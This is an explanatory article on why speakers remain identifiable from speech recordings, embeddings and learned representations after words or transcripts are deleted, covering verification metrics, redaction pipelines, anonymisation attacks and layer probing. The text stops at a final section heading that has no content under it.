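# Speaker identity in speech representations: why deleting words or transcripts leaves the voice identifiable

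## What a recording of speech reveals about the speaker

Speaker recognition means identifying who is talking from the sound of the voice. People do it effortlessly when a friend telephones, and for some four decades engineers have built machines that do it too. Both rely on traces of the speaker's body and habits, which a recording captures along with the words. A transcript omits most of these traces, so deleting it, or bleeping a name out of the audio, leaves the voice about as recognisable as before.

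Speech software turns audio into lists of numbers that companies store, compare and use to train further models. A promise to "delete a recording" may now refer to the words, the audio, the numbers a model computed from it, or the recording's influence on a trained model. Any of these can remain after the others are removed.

*Anonymizing Speech* (Champion, 2023), a doctoral thesis on disguising voices, divides speech into levels and lists what an outsider can learn from each. The meaning of the words may disclose a name or a telephone number, and the grammar may point to a language disorder. The delivery carries cues to personality, emotion, age and gender. The raw acoustics reflect the size and shape of the vocal organs and some diseases of the larynx. Removing names from a recording changes only the meaning level.

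### How body and habit make a voice

Speech begins with air leaving the lungs and meeting the vocal folds, two layered bands of muscle, ligament and membrane in the larynx. Pressure builds beneath the folds until they part and let air escape, then they close and the cycle repeats. *Effect of sex hormones on human voice physiology* describes this cycle in detail. The number of cycles per second, measured in hertz, is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. Champion gives averages of about 120 hertz for American men and 210 for American women. The folds grow longer and thicker at puberty, and the pitch drops.

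The buzz from the folds then passes through the vocal tract, the space formed by the throat, mouth and nose. This space resonates, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others, and phoneticians call the peaks formants. *Hearing the physical condition* compares the vocal tract to the hollow body of a violin, which shapes the sound of the vibrating string. Speakers turn one vowel into another by moving the tongue, lips and jaw, which shifts the formants. The size and shape of a person's tract also affect every vowel they make. This effect is a large part of timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices holding the same note at the same loudness.

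Speakers can only partly cancel out the effect of their anatomy by adjusting the tongue. Moran, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Interindividual vocal tract diversity influences the phonetic diversification of spoken languages*, used magnetic resonance scans from an existing database of 32 speakers of American English pronouncing five vowels. They marked 95 anatomical points on each image and measured the formants at the same instant. For mouth shapes, the variation within a vowel was 0.548 times the variation between vowels, while for the sounds the ratio was only 0.065. People with very different mouths therefore make very different movements to produce nearly the same vowel. However, speakers with short, rounded palates still differed consistently from speakers with long, shallow ones in timbre and in how far apart their vowels lay. The sample is small and covers only vowels, so it cannot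 show that every voice is unique, but it does show why some trace of the speaker remains whatever words they say.

Speech reveals a speaker's habits as well as their anatomy. Prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech) varies with temperament and upbringing. Accent suggests a region or a first language, and people have favourite phrases, which even a transcript preserves. *Dual learning systems in talker identification* treats average pitch and speaking rate as reliable markers of who is talking, each of which can separate talkers by itself. Pitch and the apparent length of the vocal tract are the most salient cues for human listeners, according to *Listeners form average-based representations of individual voice identities*.

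### What stays the same and what changes

An adult's voice changes little over a few days. Heald and Nusbaum (2015), in *Variability in Vowel Production within and between Days*, recorded eight students at nine in the morning, three in the afternoon and nine at night on three separate days. Pitch rose by about 9 hertz during the day and the lowest formant by about 13, while the second and third formants did not change systematically. These increases were gone by the next morning, and there was no significant difference between days. The students spoke single vowels in a laboratory, under much more controlled conditions than everyday speech.

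*Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) reviews what makes one person's voice change in everyday life. Speakers raise their pitch when talking to babies and pets or over loud noise. Whispering reduces or removes vocal fold vibration, and with it the pitch. Emotional arousal raises pitch within seconds, and colds, tiredness, smoking and depression also affect the voice. In old age speech slows, and pitch tends to fall in women and rise in men. Listeners who don't know the speakers handle this variation badly. When such listeners sorted 30 short clips of two people from a television series by speaker, they heard between four and nine different people.

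Differences between people remain detectable despite this variation. Lavan and colleagues cite a study that measured the acoustic distance between recordings of neutral, happy, unhappy and pet-directed speech. The distances within one person were large, but they did not exceed the distances between people. The listeners' mistakes in the sorting task are consistent with this, since listeners mostly attributed one person's recordings to several people and seldom attributed two people's recordings to one.

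Microphones also alter the sound of a voice, rooms add echo, telephone lines remove high frequencies, and compression for storage or streaming discards detail. These changes affect the same frequencies that carry timbre, so a recognition system has to separate them from the speaker's voice.

### From audio to a single list of numbers

Modern systems do this with a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable parameters that engineers fit to examples. The software first cuts the audio into frames, overlapping slices that typically last 25 milliseconds and start 10 milliseconds apart. Four seconds of speech give about 400 frames. For each frame, the software computes a few dozen numbers that describe how the energy spreads across low and high frequencies. The network then transforms these numbers layer by layer, combining each frame with its neighbours.

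The network still outputs one set of numbers per frame, so a long recording produces more numbers than a short one. The x-vector design, described in *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018), solves this by pooling, which means taking the mean and standard deviation of each network output over the whole recording. This yields 3,000 numbers regardless of the recording's length. Further layers compress them into a speaker embedding, a single vector (list) of 512 numbers that represents the voice in that recording. Pooling also discards the order of the frames, which helps explain why a machine can match two recordings that contain different words.

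The network is trained on recordings labelled by speaker, and its parameters are adjusted until it can identify which training speaker produced each one, without anyone programming it to measure palates or speaking rates. Engineers then remove the final layers, which match recordings to the training speakers, and keep the layers that produce the embedding. The embeddings also work for people who were not in the training data, because the features that distinguish several thousand voices tend to distinguish new ones too. Snyder and colleagues also trained on copies of the recordings with added noise, music, chatter and echo, which made the embeddings depend less on the surroundings.

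The other common design is ECAPA-TDNN, by Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*. (A TDNN, or time-delay neural network, is the type of network that x-vectors also use.) Its main change to pooling is to replace the plain average with a weighted one. If h(t,c) is the output of channel c at frame t, the pooled mean for that channel is

mean(c) = Σ α(t,c) · h(t,c), summed over all frames t,

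where the weights α(t,c) add up to 1 over the recording and the network computes them itself. Each channel has its own weights, so one may draw mostly on vowels and another on consonants. The embedding has only 192 numbers.

To compare two recordings, the software takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With two numbers instead of 192, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. The original x-vector system used a more elaborate statistical comparison, but the cosine needs no training.

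Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether two utterances come from the same person. The system accepts a pair that scores above a chosen threshold and rejects a pair that scores below it. For example, a bank computes and stores an embedding when a customer enrols, then compares it with the embedding of each later caller. The stored embedding serves as a voiceprint, a term that also has a separate legal meaning.

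### How often the machines are wrong

A verification system can reject a pair of recordings by the same speaker or accept a pair by different speakers. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. For example, if a system rejects 5 of 100 same-speaker pairs and accepts 50 of 1,000 different-speaker pairs at the same threshold, both rates are 5%, so the EER is 5%. An EER of 0% means perfect separation and 50% means guessing, so researchers who try to hide voices want a high EER.

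In the example, the system accepts 95 true pairs and 50 false ones, so about a third of its matches are wrong. This share differs from the EER because it depends on how many false pairs the attacker tries.

The usual benchmark is VoxCeleb1, which contains over 100,000 YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* gives a short history of the scores on VoxCeleb1's standard test.

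In that 2026 account, the i-vector, a statistical summary that preceded neural embeddings, had an EER of 8.8%, and ECAPA-TDNN lowered it to 0.87%. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.35% from four-second clips. The error rate depends heavily on the test, however. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) reports 0.12% on the same VoxCeleb1 test and 4.67% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech from many genres.

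Changes in the voice raise the error rate too. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), the average EER of twelve models on a collection of emotional speech is 8.3% when both recordings are neutral, 19.9% when both are angry, and 20.0% when one is neutral and the other sad. The models differ so widely that the average is a poor guide to how the best of them perform. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, compared Dutch speakers before and after surgery for oral cancer and found that verification worsened with the severity of the speech problem.

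Ageing changes the voice more slowly. In *VoxKnesset* (2026), a collection of Hebrew parliamentary speech, the equal error rate (EER) more than doubles over a gap of 15 years, even for the strongest model. Recording equipment probably also changed over those years, and the study cannot fully separate the two causes. *VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which collected weekly recordings of 293 people over as long as 17 years, also finds that ageing harms speaker verification.

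*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) uses evidence of this kind, including failures on shouted and whispered speech, to argue that a voice is not a unique imprint. This is a sound objection to treating a match as proof of identity, but it gives little reassurance to someone who wants to stay anonymous, because engineers can train models to overcome much of this weakness. Borodin and colleagues degraded the VoxCeleb1 test clips in 26 ways, using noise, filters and telephone-style compression. Training on more varied and similarly degraded speech lowered their model's EER on these clips from 7.21% to 1.99%. They caution that the degradation was artificial and that an EER below 1% on VoxCeleb1 does not prove that a model is reliable in real use.

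### Measuring an attack on a disguised voice

The same machinery serves to test speaker anonymisation, which transforms speech so that nobody can recognise the speaker while the words survive. The tester plays the attacker, runs speaker verification on the disguised recordings and reports the EER. Since the EER describes a single threshold, Champion also reports linkability, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an attacker can tell that two recordings share a speaker. For each similarity score s it takes

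max(0, P(same speaker | s) − P(different speakers | s))

and averages the result over all same-speaker pairs. If nine in ten pairs with a certain score share a speaker, the value at that score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Researchers also check that the words remain, because a disguise that turns speech into noise would pass both tests but be useless. They run speech recognition on the disguised audio and compute the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word and one missing word in a twenty-word sentence give a rate of 10%. Added words can push the rate above 100%.

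How well a voice disguise works depends on what the attacker knows. Early studies assumed an attacker who didn't know the speech had been altered. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues, 2019) criticized this as security by obscurity, since the software may be public, and proposed attackers with different levels of knowledge. Later work settled on three levels of attacker knowledge.

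| Attacker | Disguises own reference recordings with the same system | Retrains the recogniser on disguised speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | No | No |
| Lazy-informed | Yes | No |
| Semi-informed | Yes | Yes |

The semi-informed attacker does not know which substitute voice the system chose for a given utterance, but has the system and can use it to produce any amount of training material. This attacker does much better than less informed ones. In one experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, which converted each utterance to the voice of a randomly chosen person, the ignorant attacker had an EER of 30.59% and the semi-informed attacker 5.42%, close to the 4.31% for undisguised speech. Champion cites a method that stretches and compresses the audio, against which ignorant and lazy-informed attackers had EERs of about 44%, near chance, and a semi-informed attacker had 16%. A privacy figure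 is therefore hard to interpret unless the attacker is specified. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of public competitions in voice anonymisation, used all three attackers in 2020 and only the semi-informed one in 2022 and 2024 (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

### Identifying, linking, profiling and impersonating

Identification matches a voice to a name. An employer could use it to recognise an anonymous complainant, or the police to recognise a caller, if they have a named recording of that person. Searching a large collection is harder than checking one claimed identity. At a false acceptance rate of 0.35%, a search through 100,000 other people's voices would return about 350 wrong matches, so practical systems rank the candidates instead of accepting everyone above a threshold. Borodin and colleagues find that the accuracy of ranking also depends on the recordings. On VoxCeleb1,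 the closest match was the right speaker more than 99.9% of the time, while on a more varied set of YouTube clips, about 74% of the top results were right before a re-sorting step.

Linking two recordings means establishing that they have the same speaker, which does not require a name. Someone with a year of unnamed helpline calls could group them by caller and assemble a history of each caller's troubles. If one recording in a group later reveals the caller's name, it identifies the caller in all of them. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues define successful anonymisation as making utterances unlinkable to their original speaker, which is stricter than leaving out the name.

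Trait inference estimates what kind of person is speaking. Tomashenko and colleagues list age, gender, health, personality, ethnic and geographical origin, and social and economic status among the things that speech can reveal. An insurer or advertiser could act on such guesses without learning who the speaker is, and could do harm whether or not the guesses are right. Speaker embeddings carry some of this information even though they are trained only to identify speakers. *VoxKnesset*, for example, reports that general-purpose embeddings contain an age signal that carries over from one language to another.

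A recording can also help someone impersonate the speaker. Srivastava and colleagues list voice cloning (synthesising new speech in a particular person's voice) and spoofing (fooling a verification system) among the misuses of speech found online. Banks have used the voice as a credential since at least 2013, when Barclays Wealth began verifying telephone customers from up to thirty seconds of ordinary conversation. In 2023 reporters at Vice News and The Guardian separately got past such checks with synthetic voices made from about five minutes of samples. Champion describes voice conversion systems that take the target voice from an x-vector, so a synthesiser can use a stored embedding to approximate a person's voice even after the recording is gone.

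## Removing words from recordings and transcripts

Organisations that want to share or keep recordings safely usually start by redacting the words that most obviously identify people, such as names, addresses and telephone numbers. Redaction means removing or masking chosen words in the transcript, the audio, or both. A hospital may redact consultations before researchers hear them, and a call centre may redact card numbers. Software does much of this work, because paying experts to listen to every recording costs too much.

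### How software redacts a recording

Cohn, Laish and colleagues (2019), in *Audio De-identification*, gave the task a formal definition. They write the sound at time t as A(t) and the redactor's decision as R(t), which is 0 where the software removes sound and 1 everywhere else. The released recording is then

A_redacted(t) = R(t) · A(t).

Wherever R(t) is 1, the released sound is identical to the original, including the speaker's voice. This is meant to keep the rest of the conversation usable.

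*EgoEMS* (Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline for removing names and places from audio before publication. The recordings contain about 20 hours of simulated medical emergencies, performed by 46 members of rescue squads and 16 volunteers from the public. Suppose a responder says "Maria, can you hear me?" A speech recogniser transcribes the audio with a start and end time for each word, placing "Maria" between, say, 12.40 and 12.85 seconds. A language-processing program called spaCy then labels the words that name people, places and the like, a task called named entity recognition. The software masks those words in the transcript and passes their times to an audio editor, FFmpeg, which covers the same 0.45 seconds with a beep or silence. Finally, human reviewers compare the transcript with the audio and correct what the software missed.

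Other pipelines vary individual steps. *CASPER* (2025) describes a collection of spontaneous speech in which names supplied by the participants were located in the transcripts and replaced with silence in the recordings. *Named Entity Recognition for Audio De-Identification* (2022) describes a French pipeline that starts from an existing transcript and uses forced alignment, in which a program matches the known words to the audio to find when each was spoken. *Safeguarding Privacy in Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a small classifier that runs on the user's device to find sensitive stretches of speech, and tries silence, white noise and melody as masks. All of these methods leave the sound outside the masks unchanged.

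### Where redaction misses words

Speech recognition errors affect every later step. If the recogniser transcribes "Maria" as "more air", the entity detector has no name to find. Weerasinghe and colleagues compared four recognisers on ten of their noisy recordings. The best, Gemini-2.5, had a word error rate of 31% and misplaced the start and end of words by 0.18 seconds on average. WhisperX had a word error rate of 68% and an average timing error of 5.42 seconds. A timing error of 0.18 seconds can leave the first syllable of a name audible, and one of five seconds puts the beep over a different sentence.

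Cohn and colleagues measured the combined effect of such errors. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.90 on transcripts typed by people. F1 combines recall, the share of sensitive words that are found, with precision, the share of flagged words that are sensitive. When the same detector worked from the audio, F1 fell to 0.51, even though they counted a word as removed once the software had silenced 40% of it. Entity detection caused half of the misses they examined, speech recognition 45%, and wrong timing only 4%. Recognisers have improved greatly since 2019, but the EgoEMS figures suggest that some still fail on difficult recordings.

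Engineers can compensate for some of these errors. *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that mutes an extra 100 to 200 milliseconds at the edges of each sensitive word. The system also looks for stretches where someone is speaking but the recogniser produced no words, and uses a language model to estimate from the surrounding words whether each gap is likely to contain an identifier. On the company's own recordings, this second pass raised recall by about 10%. High recall can still be inadequate, because a single missed name is enough to identify a patient. On 100 written clinical notes, the system found 95% of the identifiers but caught all of them in only 79% of the notes.

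Names also recur, which gives the software more chances to miss one. *AegisVox* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that replaces names in medical conversations with invented ones. In one recording, the speaker says "Doris" twice in a row, and the system changed only the first, to "Nina". Across 601 planned replacements, the original identifier remained in 21 cases with one speech generator and 28 with another. The language model used to judge the results classified a further 92 and 40 cases, respectively, as uncertain.

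Software detects sensitive passages better when it is tailored to the type of conversation. Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, studied calls to a Chinese psychological hotline, in which callers may give their names, addresses and telephone numbers. A language model with instructions written for these calls located the sensitive passages with an F1 of 0.861, compared with 0.570 for a conventional entity recogniser. Clinicians still rated content protection lower for the hotline calls than for a short, structured speech exercise. The researchers suggest that complete detection is harder in long, open-ended conversations.

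Some identifying passages contain no name or number. A caller who says she is the only midwife on a particular island has told many listeners who she is, but an entity recogniser may flag the island and miss the profession. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes such implicit identifiers as a central weakness of redaction that relies on entity recognition. It cites work in which large language models inferred identities from context that standard anonymisation had left in place. It also cites RedactBuster, a system that uses the rest of a sentence to infer what type of entity was redacted. The risk varies with the material. Another study in the survey found that current models posed little risk to people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions.

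### Testing whether the sensitive words are gone

Researchers have often tested the protection of speech content by running a recogniser on the protected audio and treating a high word error rate as a sign of privacy. This measure counts every word equally. If a twenty-word sentence contains a first name and a surname, and the recogniser gets both names right but twelve of the other words wrong, the word error rate is 60%, even though the attacker has learned the names the speaker wanted to hide.

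Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*, therefore adapted measures that look only at named entities, including people, places, organisations and dates. The first is the named entity error rate,

NEER = (S + D) / N,

where N is the number of entity words spoken, S the number that the recogniser replaced with something else, and D the number that it dropped. In the example above, NEER is 0. The calculation first lines up the recognised text with the true transcript, so it can miss a name that turns up in the wrong place. The second measure avoids this by searching the whole recognised sentence for each name and reporting the share of names that do not appear anywhere in it.

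They applied these measures to two methods that distort the entire recording, so the names don't have to be found first. Shredding cuts the audio into blocks of between half a second and ten seconds and shuffles them. Temporal smoothing blurs the sound over windows of 125 to 500 milliseconds. Under heavy distortion, the word error rate was higher than the entity measures and so overstated how well names were protected, partly because recognisers insert words nobody said. Under the lightest settings, it was lower than the entity measures and understated the protection. For shredded audio, the search-based measure found more leaked names than NEER did, and the researchers recommend it for any method that disturbs word order.

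The same study shows how much an attacker gains from knowing what people are likely to talk about. The researchers trained one recogniser on audiobooks smoothed in the same way as the test speech. They trained a second further on smoothed speeches from the European Parliament, the source of the test recordings. With 125-millisecond smoothing, the extra training lowered the word error rate from 60% to 41%. The share of distinct entities that the attacker recognised at least once rose from 38% to 63%, while the share of other words rose only from 59% to 68%. Most of the gain came from entities that occurred in the parliamentary training speeches but not in the audiobooks. The share of these that the attacker recognised rose from 13% to 46%.

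The results for personal names were different. The stronger attacker recognised only about 5% of the personal names that had appeared in its training data. The test set contained only about 21 such names, so this amounts to a single success and is weak evidence of how safe names are in general. The results also come from one kind of speech and two methods of distortion.

### Why the voice survives successful redaction

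Even if redaction removes every sensitive word, the speaker remains recognisable because the rest of their speech is still in the recording. Common speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 compute 50 frames a second, so a 60-second recording gives 3,000 frames. Masking four seconds of speech removes 200 of them and leaves 2,800.

Now suppose that the speaker embedding is the plain average of the frames. Let m be the average of all 3,000 frames, r the average of the 200 removed frames, and k the average of those that remain. Since 3,000m = 2,800k + 200r,

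k − m = (200 / 2,800) · (m − r) ≈ 0.07 · (m − r).

Removing the frames moves the embedding by about 7% of the gap between the overall average and the average of the removed frames. For example, if each frame has two numbers, the overall average could be (3, 4) and the average of the removed frames (4, −3). These vectors are at right angles, so the removed speech is very different from the overall average. Even so, the new average is about (2.93, 4.50), and its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.998.

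The calculation assumes that the model computes each frame independently and that the embedding is a simple average. Real networks mix each frame with its neighbours, so a mask also changes the frames around it. They also weight the frames unequally and pass the result through further layers, which can enlarge or shrink the shift. A beep left in the recording adds 200 frames that don't resemble speech and may pull the average further, but an attacker can cut it out before computing the embedding. The 7% therefore only illustrates the scale of the shift, which may differ in any particular system.

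Redaction often removes less than four seconds from each minute of real conversation. About 2% of the words in Cohn and colleagues' test conversations were identifying. If those words are of average length, redacting them removes 1.2 seconds per minute, or 60 of 3,000 frames at 50 frames per second. The average over all frames then moves by 60/2,940, or about 2%, of the gap between it and the average of the removed frames. The verification model ReDimNet2+ needed only four seconds of speech to achieve its low error rate on VoxCeleb1. A redactor would have to mask 56 seconds of each minute to leave an attacker with that little speech.

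Experiments on clinical recordings confirm that a voice alone can identify a patient. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) tried to match speakers without demographic data or other records. *CANDOR* (2026), which presents a collection of speech from people with dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used in speaking), summarises their figures. With 100,000 comparisons, there were 0.02 false matches for every true one, so about 98% of the matches were right. With six million comparisons, there were 1.41 false matches for every true one, so only about 41% were right. The number of other people in the search protected these speakers, but an attacker who already knows that someone took part in a study can skip most of that search.

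### What each kind of deletion leaves

The table compares four common cases.

| What the holder does | Words that remain | Voice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Masks keywords in the audio | All but the masked ones | Unchanged outside the masks |
| Deletes the transcript, keeps the audio | All of them, after a new transcription | Unchanged |
| Deletes the audio, keeps speaker embeddings | Very little | Enough to recognise the speaker, and to help imitate them |
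| Keeps only the transcript | All of them | None of the sound, though habits of wording remain |

Deleting a transcript achieves the least, since anyone with the audio can make another. In their AegisVox tests, Singh and colleagues extracted 25,778 medical facts from transcripts of 390 simulated consultations and other clinical conversations. As a check on their method, they transcribed the original audio again, and the new transcripts contained 97% of those facts.

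If the holder deletes the audio and keeps the embeddings, nobody can replay the conversation, but a stored embedding still matches the speaker's next call as well as it did before. Keeping a vector for every frame instead of one pooled vector is worse for privacy, because the sequence of frames also preserves much of what the person said.

Medical researchers already publish numbers derived from speech while restricting the recordings. *HUPA*, a paper on a collection of Spanish voices, describes the Bridge2AI-Voice release, which makes spectrograms and other features from 833 participants public but keeps the raw audio under controlled access. According to *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, each spectrogram records the energy in 60 frequency bands over time. Speaker recognition networks take this kind of data as input, and speech synthesisers routinely turn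 spectrograms into sound, so withholding the raw audio does not by itself conceal the voice. *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment* withheld its recordings as personally identifiable under European law, but published values for other speech-derived features from 837 participants who had agreed to further research. The risk depends on how detailed the published values are. A full spectrogram may be enough to recognise someone, while a speaking rate only slightly reduces the number of possible speakers.

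Of the four kinds of deletion, only discarding the audio and keeping the transcript removes pitch and timbre. But a transcript file can also contain the start and end times that redaction software needs, which show how fast a person speaks and where they pause. Cui and colleagues' software also estimates each speaker's age and gender from the voice and stores both in the transcript file. None of the four deletions affects a model that has already trained on the recording.

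### Replacing the voice along with the words

Masking words and disguising a voice solve different problems, so some engineers combine them. In *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization*, Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak (2026) describe a system they built for live speech, intended for uses such as remote therapy and support hotlines. The system is a cascade in which a recogniser, Whisper, turns speech into text in blocks of about 0.7 to 1.3 seconds. A detector marks personal information in each block, and a synthesiser reads the text aloud in an artificial voice. Only text passes between the recogniser and the synthesiser, so the original sound never reaches the listener.

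The new speech begins about 0.7 seconds after the original, with 711 milliseconds spent on recognition and synthesis and 6 on one of the faster detectors. The delay would grow during continuous talk because the synthetic speech typically lasts 1.33 times as long as the original, so a minute of talk would take 80 seconds to play. The word error rate on audiobook recordings rose from under 2% to about 11%, compared with 4% to 5% for similar systems that do not have to work live.

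On voice privacy, the system's equal error rate was between 44% and 48%, close to the ideal of 50%, compared with 0.4% to 10.5% for the original speech. Kacprzak and colleagues describe the attacker as semi-informed, but they retrained its recogniser on disguised speech from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge instead of on their own system's output. An attacker who trained on that output might do better.

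Removing personal information was much harder. In a collection of spoken commands, one detector found the labelled entities with an F1 of 87% on correct transcripts but 55% on the live recogniser's output, which had a word error rate of 24%. Even on written dialogues, which had no recognition errors, the detector with the highest F1 failed to match about four in ten entities exactly when the text was fed in a few words at a time. If the system misses a name, the synthesiser pronounces it in the new voice, and a listener can identify the speaker without recognising the voice.

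## Speaker identity inside learned speech representations

A cascade hides the voice by passing only text between components. Much speech software passes vectors instead. These often come from a self-supervised speech model, which engineers train on large amounts of unlabelled audio and then reuse for tasks such as transcription, translation and emotion recognition. The best-known models are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. An organisation that deletes its recordings may keep the vectors, since its other software can use them in place of the audio. Deleting the recordings then protects speakers only to the extent that the vectors lack information about their voices.

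### How a model without speaker labels encodes the speaker

Self-supervised training resembles a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Huo and Dunbar (2025) describe the steps for the standard-size versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. Seven layers of filters turn the waveform into frames 20 milliseconds apart, and the training program hides some of them. Twelve more layers, called Transformer layers, combine each frame with the others in the recording and produce an output for each hidden frame. The model must then pick that frame's label from a list of candidates. A clustering program creates HuBERT's labels by sorting frames into groups that sound alike, while wav2vec 2.0 forms its own groups as it trains, so neither model needs labels written by people.

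Let x be the model's output for a hidden frame, e(c) the vector for the correct label c, and C the set of candidate labels. Training reduces the loss

L = −log [ exp(cos(x, e(c)) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(x, e(k)) / τ) ], summed over all labels k in C,

where τ is a fixed number that sets how much differences in cosine count. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and there are two candidates, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5. The loss is 0.02 if the correct label is the one with 0.9, and 4.02 if it is the one with 0.5. The speaker's identity does not appear anywhere in the formula.

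The audio that enters the network still contains the voice, and nothing in the training requires the network to discard it. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) also tested untrained networks with random parameters. A classifier could identify speakers even from these networks' representations, and it did so better in later layers, perhaps because these average over more of the recording. Speakers were harder to identify from the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, data2vec, than from the untrained networks, so training had weakened the speaker information in at least those layers.

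Knowing the voice may also help the model predict the label of a missing frame. Frames that sound alike share a label, and a vowel sounds different from a child than from an old man, so the voice on either side of the gap could narrow down the options. Huo and Dunbar's experiments fit this explanation. They trained HuBERT in rounds. The first round's labels came from clusters of acoustic measurements, and each later round's came from clusters of the previous model's vectors. After one round, the correlation with speaker identity was highest in the final layers. It dropped there after the second round and again after the third, while the correlation with words rose. Swapping HuBERT's loss for the wav2vec 2.0 version made no comparable difference. The final layers apparently keep whatever the labels depend on, and labels taken from a trained model depend less on the voice.

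This cannot be the whole explanation. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) examines CPC, an older type of model that learns to tell the true next frames of a recording from false ones. The false frames all came from the same speaker as the true ones, so recognising the voice did not help the model reject them. A simple classifier could still identify the speaker from a single frame of the larger CPC model's representations, with an error rate of 0.45%. The paper leaves open why a model trained this way encodes the speaker at all.

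### Probing a layer for the speaker

Researchers measure what a layer contains by probing it. They freeze the speech model's parameters, run labelled recordings through the model and collect the vectors from one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the label, such as the speaker's name, from those vectors alone, and measure its accuracy on other recordings. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is easiest to recover.

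In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 models from four families using TextrolSpeech, a collection of over 330 hours of English speech by 1,327 people. They averaged each utterance's frames into one vector and fed it to a classifier with a single hidden layer of 500 units. The classifiers predicted the speaker, gender, emotion, and whether pitch, tempo and energy were high, normal or low. The researchers trained them on 212,400 utterances, used 23,603 to choose the best layer for each property, and kept 200 for the final test. The table gives test results for five of the models. Layer 0 is the output of the filters before the first Transformer layer.

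| Model | Transformer layers | Speaker: best layer, accuracy | Pitch: best layer, accuracy | Tempo: best layer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-Base | 12 | 0, 75.0% | 1, 93.0% | 9, 83.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0-Base | 12 | 3, 84.5% | 1, 94.0% | 8, 84.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0-Large | 24 | 19, 96.5% | 1, 93.0% | 15, 86.5% |
| WavLM-Large | 24 | 3, 99.5% | 3, 92.5% | 20, 86.0% |
| HuBERT-XLarge | 48 | 6, 95.0% | 3, 93.5% | 48, 89.5% |

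Random guessing among 1,327 speakers would be right less than 0.1% of the time, so even the weakest result is far above chance. WavLM-Large does best. Its training includes noisy audio with several people talking, and telling the voices apart helps a model follow one of them.

Pitch was easiest to recover in the first few layers of every model, and speaking rate in much deeper ones. Pitch is present in each frame, while a model has to compare frames over a longer stretch to represent speaking rate. In several of the larger models, speaker accuracy fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end, although speech researchers had generally assumed that the last layers keep the words and lose the voice. In wav2vec 2.0-Large, it was highest at layer 19 of 24. An engineer therefore cannot assume that vectors from a late layer are safe to keep.

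The 99.5% figure comes from 199 correct answers out of 200, a test small enough that the true accuracy could be as low as about 97%. The 98.7% that WavLM-Large scored on the 23,603 validation utterances is more precise. A more serious problem is that Chiu and colleagues divided training and validation data by utterance, so the same people, and probably the same recording sessions, were in both. A classifier could have learned to recognise a microphone or a room along with the voice. The task was also to pick a name from a fixed list, which is easier than deciding whether two recordings of strangers match. The emotion scores, between 88.5% and 94%, are less impressive than they look because at least 84% of the collection is labelled "neutral". A classifier that always gave that answer would score about 84% on a sample with the same mix.

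Chiu and colleagues also probed speaker embeddings from ECAPA-TDNN and two other designs. The embeddings identified the speaker in 98% to 99% of the test utterances but predicted tempo in only 68% to 72%, compared with 83% to 90% for the self-supervised models. Someone who obtains an organisation's self-supervised vectors may therefore learn nearly as much about a speaker's identity as they would from its speaker embeddings, and more about how the person spoke.

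High accuracy shows that the layer contains speaker information that a classifier can extract. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a small classifier cannot use. A larger classifier might find it, but then it is harder to tell whether the accuracy is due to the layer or the classifier. This hardly matters for a privacy test, since an attacker can use any classifier.

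Probing also cannot show that the model itself uses the information. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* by altering a model they had further trained to identify speakers. They located the units that responded specifically to women's or to men's voices and set their contribution to zero. Erasing the "female" units raised the identification error by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men, while erasing the "male" units raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. The model evidently relied on those units. Lin and colleagues suggest that engineers might one day erase a single speaker the same way, but the study did not test this.

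### Speech sounds and voices in separate directions

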